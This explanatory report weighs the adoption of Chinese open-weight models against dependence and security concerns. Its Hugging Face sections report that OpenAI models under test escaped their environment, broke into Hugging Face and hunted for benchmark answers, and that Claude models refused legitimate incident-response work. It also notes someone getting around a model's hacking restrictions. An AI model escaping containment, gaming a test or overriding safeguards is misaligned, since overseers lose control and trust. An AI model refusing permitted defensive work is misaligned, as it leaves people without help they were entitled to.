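# Chinese and American open-weight AI models: relative standing, adoption and the risk of dependence

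## What open-weight models are and who makes them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Most leading Chinese developers release their best language models this way. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell access to their best models without publishing the weights. Companies and public bodies in many countries, including the United States, now build on the Chinese models, but people disagree about whether this is wise. Critics fear that China will gain leverage over users, or that the models contain something harmful. Defenders reply that nobody can take back a model a user has already downloaded. The risk depends largely on how the user runs the model, because "using a Chinese model" can mean several different arrangements.

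### Weights, openness and licences

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text as a series of short pieces called tokens, predicts a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in that calculation. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts well. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight. The download and free software for running models together make a working model.

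Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places models on a spectrum of openness. Users of a closed model can send queries and get responses but can't see how it works. With an open-source model, the developer publishes the weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data. Open-weight models fall in between, because the developer publishes the weights but not a full account of how it produced them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that full openness is uncommon. The industry also uses the terms loosely. DeepSeek's V4 announcement (2026), for instance, described an open-weight model as "open-sourced". Chinese developers publish a fair amount besides the weights, often including technical reports and some code. Outsiders mainly lack the training data, so they can't rebuild the model or check what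 it learned from.

A company can, however, change a model it has downloaded, by training it further on its own documents or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. The result is a derivative. Brookings recounts an example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company whose website hosts most of the files discussed here. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's Claude models to help investigate, but the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work. The staff then turned to a compressed derivative of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The American chip company Nvidia had made the derivative, and Z.ai had no part in the work.

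The licence determines what a user may legally do with the weights. Meinhardt and colleagues saw Chinese developers moving towards looser terms, but that trend is less clear than it looked a year ago. DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive and also grants patent rights. The September 2026 model card for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash still lists the MIT licence.

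Moonshot, by contrast, has made its licence more restrictive. Its K2 licence of July 2025 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. The K3 licence, which Willison quotes, requires any company in the business of serving models to others to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Every big cloud company exceeds that threshold. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) calls the K3 licence a modified MIT licence, but Willison notes that Moonshot has dropped that name and uses the term "open weight" rather than "open source".

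### Three ways to use a Chinese model

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own app or its API, a paid connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. The developer then receives every prompt and every file the customer attaches, and decides which model answers.

In September 2026 DeepSeek used its power to replace a model it hosts. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash announcement (2026) said that from 14 September all requests for V4-Pro would go to the newer, smaller V4.1-Flash, at the new model's rates, until a V4.1-Pro was ready. V4-Pro had been fully released only a month earlier. DeepSeek cited tests in which the replacement was better, faster and cheaper, and many customers may have been pleased. But customers who had carefully tested V4-Pro for a particular task had only four days' notice that a different model would be doing it. TrustList's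 *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot's K2 series closed to new API users on 31 October and will go offline by the end of December. American companies can also replace or retire the models they serve, and customers of closed models have no copy of the weights to run instead.

A second company can also download the weights and sell access to the model from its own servers. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosting companies, already offered the model from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The host sees the prompts, but Moonshot does not unless it is the host. A host can compress, replace or drop the model, much as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, but the customer can usually get the same model from a competitor. Moonshot's licence does give it legal power over large hosts. It can refuse to sign an agreement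 or go to court, but it cannot control the model on the host's machines.

The choice of host matters because a customer can move off DeepSeek's servers and still be on another Chinese company's. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

The remaining option is self-hosting, which means running the downloaded model on hardware the user owns or rents. Prompts stay on machines the user controls, the user decides whether to change the model, and the developer cannot shut it off. Anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep running it unchanged after 14 September.

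| Way of using the model | Who receives the data | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Another company's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company | The hosting company, though the user can often move to another |
| Self-hosting | The user (on rented machines, the cloud company may also have access) | The user | The user, or the cloud company that rents out the machines |

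Self-hosting a flagship model is expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Like most large Chinese models, K3 has a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computation by dividing the weights into blocks called experts and using only 16 of the 896 for each token. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the active parameters at 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. But all the experts have to stay loaded, because the next token may need different ones. Most organisations that want to use K3 without Moonshot's servers will probably buy access from another hosting company.

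Smaller models are easier to run. DeepSeek's V4-Flash is a 160-gigabyte download (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), and some developers offer models of around a billion parameters that run on a phone. The claim that users "can simply run it themselves" may therefore be true of one Chinese model and unrealistic for another.

### Dependence and security exposure

Much of the debate conflates dependence with security exposure. Dependence is how much a user would lose by doing without a supplier, and therefore how much leverage the supplier has. Security exposure is the harm a user could suffer from a model's behaviour or from where the user's data go.

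A user can be heavily exposed to a model's developer without depending on it much, or the reverse. Suppose a small law firm pastes client letters into DeepSeek's app for translation. Its exposure is considerable because the letters go to DeepSeek's servers, but it could easily switch to another app. Now suppose a manufacturer self-hosts a Qwen model, has trained it further on ten years of maintenance records, and plans to move to each new Qwen version. None of its data go to Alibaba, but if the new versions stopped coming, it would have to redo much of that work on another model or keep using an increasingly outdated one.

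The manufacturer is also exposed, because self-hosting gives it control over where its data go but doesn't change what is in the weights. If someone had trained in a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, the manufacturer would have downloaded it with the model. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that an open model does not by itself free users from its maker, and that their dependence varies with how much of the rest of the technology they use, from the hardware up, comes from foreign suppliers.

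### The developers

Five Chinese developers come up most often. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, the broadest of the families, with models for everything from phones to data centres. Z.ai, still often called by its former name, Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and has state bodies among its investors. MiniMax is a start-up listed on the Hong Kong exchange.

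The five companies are rivals, though Alibaba has invested in two of the others, Moonshot and Z.ai, as has Tencent, another Chinese technology giant with its own models. When Moonshot announced K3, Z.ai's shares fell 21.9% by midday and MiniMax's 13.8%, according to AskFuzz, citing Reuters. MiniMax was then working on a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. Alibaba has a large cloud on which to sell its models, whereas DeepSeek and Z.ai, at least as of late 2025, had none and relied on other companies' infrastructure. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations, including these five, that release powerful open models. Another is the search company Baidu, whose chief executive loudly advocated closed models until the company changed course in June 2025.

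Several large American companies have released open models. Meta built its reputation in AI on them, Google and Microsoft have published some, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss-120b, which in December 2025 was the highest-ranked American open model on a popular leaderboard. But OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) slightly oversimplifies when it names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as closed developers and presents Nvidia, with its open Nemotron 3.5, as breaking the American pattern. Smaller American companies, including Reflection and Poolside, also work on open models, and the main open developer in Europe is Mistral, in Paris.

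### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

For about two years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the leading open models were American. Developers usually started from Meta's Llama, and many Chinese laboratories built their early models on it or copied its design. Alibaba's first Qwen model appeared in April 2023, but Qwen did not overtake Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face until September 2025.

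DeepSeek had already released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers, on 20 January 2025, according to its own list of releases (2026). R1 was free, cheap to run and good enough for many uses, though not the best model for every purpose. It shocked investors so much that Nvidia lost more value in one day than any company had before in American stock market history. DeepSeek also published small versions made through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. It built them on Qwen and Llama, so part of the Chinese release was based on an American model family.

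Qwen3 followed on 29 April 2025, Kimi K2 on 11 July and GLM-4.5 on 28 July. The models of 2026 were far larger. DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April, with V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters compared with R1's 671 billion, and Willison thought it was the largest open-weight model yet. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described K3 as causing alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley, although Moonshot conceded that the best American models were still ahead. GLM-5.3 and the full release of V4-Pro followed in August, and V4.1-Flash on 10 September.

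Moonshot's latest flagship is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company made by training K3 further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, dated 23 October, announced that the model was available immediately on Moonshot's own services and that the weights would follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights had been released.

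K3 had also gone on sale first, on 16 July, and its weights could be downloaded from 27 July. DeepSeek's August update of V4-Pro reached the API first too, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could not at first tell whether the weights would follow, though they soon did. Until the weights were out, customers could get these models only on the developer's terms, as with a closed American model. The gap has been short so far, but the developer decides each time whether to publish the weights, and does so when the product is already on sale.

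## The case that Chinese models will create a dependence like Huawei's

The fullest statement of this fear is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page joint report published on 20 November 2026 by Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. The two Republicans believe American companies are repeating with Chinese AI models what the country did with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE and with drones from DJI. In those cases, they argue, customers bought a cheap, good-enough Chinese product despite early warnings, and it was everywhere by the time Washington acted. In the headline of the accompanying press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China said China was trying to get American companies "addicted".

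The chairmen began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. The committees collected documents, written answers and the companies' own evaluations of models. They also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, security executives and academics. Three companies can show how firms come to adopt Chinese models but not how dependent the whole economy is, and the chairmen present them only as illustrations.

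The chairmen became more sympathetic to companies between April and July. In April they told Airbnb that firms like it were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In their July letter to DoorDash, they accepted that companies have ordinary reasons to choose these models, including to avoid relying on a handful of closed American suppliers, which is also a worry about dependence (quoted in House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Chinese industry experts told the state newspaper Global Times that the inquiry was political and would raise American companies' costs (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). The chairmen partly concede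 the point about costs, since they want a cheap American alternative as well as safeguards.

### How the chairmen expect dependence to develop

The argument starts with low prices. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index of ability, at $1.20 per million tokens against $4.81, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The chairmen attribute such prices partly to state money. They write that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses and keep operating with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Luong also attributes the low prices to Chinese customers' unwillingness to pay much for software. API prices matter little, however, to a company that hosts the model itself. Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that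 they had never paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Next, customers embed the model by training it further on their own records and writing software around it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months.

Some buyers also use products built on derivatives of Chinese models without knowing the models' origin. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was based on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer worked it out. The chairmen expect many more such cases, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on.

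The supplier then tightens its terms. The chairmen point to stricter new licences, like Kimi K3's, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. By then, switching away from the models is slow and expensive, and they fear that policymakers will face "another costly rip and replace effort".

Each of these steps is plausible, and the first three are already happening to some extent. The chairmen also believe that Beijing intends the whole sequence. They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The second phrase is surprisingly frank, but it comes from researchers describing a strategy, not officials adopting one,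 and many governments would like the world to use their country's software. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sides with the chairmen and says the Communist Party treats advanced AI as a tool of economic dominance and political control. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or resorted to it because it had too few chips.

### The five findings

The chairmen organise their evidence under five findings:

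1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies adopt them for their cost, their adaptability and their near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open model that competes on both price and quality.
3. Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, and American firms sell them training data.
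4. China gives weights away deliberately, to make other countries dependent, and its developers have now begun to collect.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year. In the latest independent ranking the House committees looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Company spending can't measure dependence on these models, because downloading them involves no contract or invoice. Download counts can't measure it either, because they include people who tried a model once and gave up on it.

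Only some of the findings concern dependence. If Chinese developers copied American models, that would be a grievance whether or not users could easily switch to other models. Hidden differences in behaviour are a security risk that could harm a company in its first week with a model. The Huawei argument depends on how widely companies use the models, whether they have alternatives and whether Beijing means to exploit their reliance. The lack of an American alternative may matter most, because a customer with a good substitute can leave when the terms get worse, whatever the supplier intended. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China, thought the report mattered because it showed the risk of America not competing seriously in cheap open models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

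### Luong's two feedback loops

The chairmen worry mainly about how customers get stuck with a supplier. Luong describes two feedback loops through which Chinese suppliers might keep improving, giving customers less and less reason to leave.

One loop is digital. A developer publishes a model, and others adapt it and put many of the results online. Chinese laboratories learn from this work and from each other's releases, so their next models are better and attract more users. For example, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. By then developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen.

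The other loop is in the physical economy, where cheap open models let factories, warehouses and robot makers use AI. This use generates data that nobody could collect from the internet. Developers can use the data to improve their models, and better models make more uses worthwhile. At one factory in Guangdong, AI using high-definition cameras improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan a year.

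A small, specialised model that spots faulty parts on a production line doesn't need a giant data centre, and its maker can start from a free Qwen model and train it further in days. American export controls restrict the advanced chips needed to train the largest models, so they do little to slow this kind of work. Luong worries that Chinese models could become the default starting point for developers around the world, who would then depend on "infrastructure with embedded censorship and potential security vulnerabilities".

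The digital loop is the better documented of the two, but American laboratories can also use it, learning from Qwen and its derivatives just as DeepSeek learned from Llama. China gains mostly because developers get used to Qwen and write their tools for it.

The evidence for the physical loop is weaker. The Guangdong factory saved money, but Luong does not show that its data improved anyone's next model, which is the step that would make it a loop. Luong also quotes a co-founder of Z.ai who complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Foreign users of downloaded models mostly don't add data to this loop. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the House committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. If the loop does work, its main result will be better Chinese industrial models, which other countries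 might later come to depend on.

Luong acknowledges that success with open models had not yet given China a clear lead in finished products. The research organisation RAND estimated that American models received 93% of visits to language-model websites in August 2025. That estimate is more than a year old and excludes downloaded models running inside other companies' products, which are what the chairmen worry about.

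### Giving away the weights to sell what surrounds them

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks both sides pay too much attention to the weights. A model is no use without chips, cloud services, software and people who know how to operate it. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives away the weights so that it can sell the rest.

Alibaba is the clearest case. Qwen brings customers to Alibaba's cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify roughly $17 billion a year of spending on new infrastructure. Moonshot has no cloud business, but it sells access to its models, and its API revenue has reportedly tripled since K3 came out.

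DeepSeek may be helping to sell Chinese chips. In August 2025 it released a model in an unfamiliar number format that it said it had designed for the coming generation of Chinese chips. When its V4 preview came out the following spring, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. Sharma thinks that if everyone uses a model that runs especially well on Chinese chips, some users will eventually buy the chips. This hasn't happened yet, and Sharma concedes that getting a Chinese model to work on American chips still takes only days.

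American companies also give models away for commercial reasons, and Meta put a restrictive clause into Llama's licence. Sharma sees a difference in where the money ends up, with Meta's strategy supporting a private advertising business and the Chinese one supporting state-backed chips and data centres. That difference matters more to someone worried about China's national strength than to a customer who wants to know how hard it would be to switch to another model.

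Sharma's argument is stronger when it concerns future releases. Users who want to keep up with their competitors need new versions, and only the developer can supply them. Lawfare quotes Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, as saying in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models. The phrase "right now" leaves open a change of policy once enough people use them.

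Meinhardt and colleagues found Chinese developers trying various ways to turn adoption of their free models into revenue, with uncertain long-term prospects. This weakens the idea that the free releases are part of a plan that is working smoothly, but it may not reassure users much, because a developer that is losing money has good reason to tighten its terms or stop publishing its best models.

### How well the Huawei and DJI comparison holds up

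On 8 October 2012 the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee and its senior Democrat jointly reported on Huawei and ZTE, warning that China had the means, opportunity and motive to misuse its telecoms companies. Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues*, were already concerned about consumers' "growing dependence" on a small group of equipment makers. Pennington (2012), in *US panel*, reported that they wanted regulators to block Huawei and ZTE from buying or merging with American companies, and the government to keep the two firms' equipment out of its own systems. They only advised private companies to consider the long-term security risk, according to the Regulatory Review's *Do Chinese Telecom Companies Pose a Threat to U.S. National Security?*

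Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying Huawei equipment because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later set aside $1.9 billion to remove it. The approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, so Congress had to provide another $3 billion, and Sharma notes that the work is still unfinished after six years.

DJI's drones spread in much the same way, to federal agencies, police departments, farmers and the operators of power lines and pipelines. The government did not restrict new foreign-made drone models and components until December 2025.

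The comparison with Huawei is strong on how such products spread. Chinese models appeal to American companies for the same reason Huawei's equipment did, and advice about long-term risk is no more likely to stop a company with a tight budget now than it was in 2012. The government has again been slow to act. By the time the House report came out, Chinese models were already handling about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb and its guests and hosts.

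The Huawei comparison is much weaker on what the supplier can do once its product is in use. Telecoms equipment needs spare parts and software updates, usually from its maker. A DJI drone will keep flying without the company's help until something breaks. Downloaded weights need no upkeep from their developer. Sharma, who takes the Huawei precedent seriously, agrees that it fails for the weights themselves, and sees the real resemblance in the financing, training and infrastructure that Chinese companies sell alongside them.

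Models also seem easier to replace. DoorDash's six months applied to one embedded model, and the company said it could drop most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. It had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, so it is unlikely to depend on any one developer, although Beijing could in principle restrict them all at once. But DoorDash has many engineers. A small hospital or water company that bought a product with a Chinese model inside might not know that it needed to switch, and might find switching much harder.

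This is close to the chairmen's own answer to the objection. Inspectors can find a radio on a mast and remove it, but an adapted and renamed model may be inside many products without a label. The chairmen are right that this would make a clean-up difficult, and they recommend an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models behind a product. But hidden copies are hard for the supplier to find too, and Moonshot can't charge or threaten a user it doesn't know about. Hidden spread therefore mostly adds to security exposure. If someone discovered a backdoor in a popular model, many of the affected companies wouldn't know they had it. Hidden spread adds to dependence mainly where a government orders everyone to stop using the model.

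The $5 billion bill came from just such an order, after Washington decided that the equipment had to go. Huawei had not cut off rural America, and Sharma points out that no case of China using a Huawei backdoor to spy has been publicly confirmed. The bill therefore shows how expensive it is to end a dependence late, but not that China ever used this one against the United States. The chairmen could reply that leverage is most valuable in a crisis, when it is too late to start replacing the technology.

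Ethiopia is a better example of a supplier's power. In 2006 ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government awarded enormous contracts without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Users of Chinese models, by contrast, can choose among rival suppliers from the start.

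Sharma calls today's dependence on Chinese models "shallow", because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not locked in. The dependence would deepen if customised versions, software tools and trained engineers built up around Chinese models faster than users could switch to others.

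## The case for using open models wherever they come from

People who defend open models also worry about dependence, but mainly on American companies. A business that builds on Claude or ChatGPT can use the model only while its developer keeps offering it, and on the developer's terms. Once a business has downloaded an open model, it can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or loses a dispute with a government. If that is right, control of the copy matters more than who made the model, and a company running a Chinese model on its own machines depends less on its supplier than a customer of a closed American service does.

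### The two industry letters

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 revived Washington's interest in restricting Chinese models. On 22 July nearly 200 startups, calling themselves the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The group included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They wanted better American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They named Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3 among the models Americans should be able to use, according to iFeng's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026). The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported that the association's director,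 Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer" and accepted that some safeguards might be necessary.

A broader open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. Counts of its signatories differ because companies kept joining. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported 25 at launch, including Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and Mistral. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 later that day. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft has since counted more than 270. OpenAI and Google were absent at first but joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the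 letter's claims about security.

The open letter appeared eight days after Moonshot announced K3, but it never mentions China. Its signatories defend open models in general and ask for help building American ones, such as more computing power for startups and researchers. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, read the letter as a warning that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems, which makes Chinese models sound like the outcome to avoid. Still, most of the letter's arguments apply to any open model.

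The letter doesn't mention China, which probably made it easier to sign. A company could support it because it wanted more American open models, without having any view on Kimi, so the 270 signatures don't amount to endorsements of Chinese models. The startups' letter has fewer signatories but is much clearer about Chinese models.

Two policy articles differ in a similar way. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models outright. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* warns that restricting American developers from publishing their own weights would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Developers have already made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, roughly double the number Luong gave for late 2025. Just Security thus shares much of the House chairmen's fear that the world will build on Chinese technology. It defends American openness as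 the way to compete, and offers little support to an American company that wants to use Qwen.

### What the signatories stand to gain

Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, whichever country the models come from, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* on the day of the letter. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia's chips, so users of open models may become more important customers. Replit sells software tools that run on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap. DoorDash also signed the letter while the House committees were investigating its use of Chinese models.

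OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because free models compete with its own. Forlini suspects that the company mainly dislikes the government deciding which models anyone may offer. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "the open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", argued on the first day that the closed developers had stayed away because the letter recommends replacing expensive models with cheap ones. That explanation was at best incomplete, since two of the three signed within days.

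Huxiu also noticed double counting among the signatories. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group that Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025, signed one letter alongside both of them. Y Combinator was also behind the startups' letter, so the two letters are not independent. A ban would send customers to OpenAI and Anthropic, so commercial motives are a reason to check the claims on both sides.

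### Control over the copy

According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, many organisations see the control they get from self-hosting as their answer to the security worries in this debate. A company that hosts a model itself can audit how the model handles its data, and can even run it offline.

Some uses also require the model to run locally. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant data centre and has to keep working if the connection fails.

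Brookings also expects open models to have a wider variety of harnesses, its term for the software around a model that turns it into a product. Claude Code, for example, is Anthropic's harness for using Claude to write programs. Brookings reasons that anyone can build a harness for an open model. This seems overstated, since outside companies also build products on closed models through their APIs. With an open model, they can also change the model itself.

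The argument about control is the most direct answer to the Huawei comparison, but it applies fully only to organisations that host the models themselves, and even they have no say in whether there will be a next version.

### Lower prices

The signatories of Microsoft's open letter want every organisation to "match the right model to the right job" and pay for the most capable models only when a problem needs them. According to Fortune (2026), DoorDash's managers plan to do this by keeping the most sensitive tasks with an American provider and giving routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese models.

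Companies that don't use Chinese models may benefit from them too. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on an industry whose customers are spending heavily.

The Little Tech Association called the loss of these models a "tax on intelligence" because American startups would pay more while their foreign rivals kept using Kimi and Qwen. People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) repeated the phrase. Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, told reporters that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". That is a founder's guess, and it is hard to reconcile with DoorDash's statement that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately. But even if no companies fail, the tax argument holds as long as the price difference is large, like the one between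 Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 in January.

Brookings compares a ban with America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It blames those tariffs for higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home, and for speeding up Chinese dominance of markets elsewhere. A ban on Chinese AI models would probably have a similar effect on American prices and choice. The effect abroad is more doubtful, because Chinese carmakers were selling good, cheap cars to other countries and would probably have done well there regardless of America's tariffs.

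The House chairmen would answer that subsidised prices may not last. That matters mainly to companies that use an API or plan to adopt each new version.

### Relying on a few American vendors

The open letter's signatories warn that putting advanced AI behind a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure". A breach, a hidden fault or one company's decision could then affect many users at once. Brookings also warns that a handful of dominant companies might shape regulation to keep competitors out. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the leading closed developers of already trying to do this. He called them a "duopoly" in terms of revenue that wanted the government to eliminate its open competition. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) also said a ban could lock in the dominance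 of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The best evidence for this worry comes from June 2026, when the American government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had received reports that someone had got around Fable's restrictions on hacking tasks. They also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about its own safeguards. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes both interventions. The block on Anthropic's models was temporary, but it alarmed several senators. According to Fortune, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that customers around the world would "plan around that uncertainty", partly by adopting Chinese models.

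So customers of closed American models have already lost access at short notice, which is what the House chairmen fear from China. An American company might accept this because it trusts its own government to act for good reasons and lift the restriction soon. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Indonesia has less reason to trust the American government to do so.

The concentration argument supports having alternatives, though, and they need not be Chinese. A buyer worried about OpenAI and Anthropic could choose Google, or an open model from Nvidia or Mistral. The argument requires Chinese models only if the other open models aren't good enough. A company that moved everything to Chinese models would also swap one kind of concentration for another, because even rival Chinese developers answer to the same government. DoorDash's plan to divide its work between suppliers fits the argument better.

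### The Hugging Face investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models used a previously unknown flaw in software called Artifactory to get online, then searched Hugging Face's datasets for the benchmark's answers, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset that caused the company's processing system to run the intruder's code, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

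Hugging Face wanted to use AI to help make sense of a log of more than 17,000 actions. This meant giving a model real attack commands and malicious code, as an attacker would. After Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work, Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Using AI agents to read the log, the staff did in hours what would usually have taken days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company's systems. According to Forkast, Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so Hugging Face didn't need Z.ai's permission to use it.

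This strongly supports the argument about control, because Hugging Face could do urgent work that its suppliers would not allow and kept sensitive data in-house just after a break-in. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the American models that had failed it.

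Hugging Face's disclosure compares GLM-5.2 only with models behind commercial APIs. It gives no reason to think that a capable American open model would have refused the job or done it badly, so the case is much better evidence for having an open model than for having a Chinese one.

The closed models' refusals were also a policy choice that their developers could change. SC Media reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer their most capable hacking models to approved security teams. A company that had joined such a programme beforehand might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would still have needed the vendor's approval, and its data would normally have gone to the vendor. Hugging Face's trouble was not unusual. SC Media quotes a security specialist who still uses an older Claude model because the newer ones block too much legitimate analysis.

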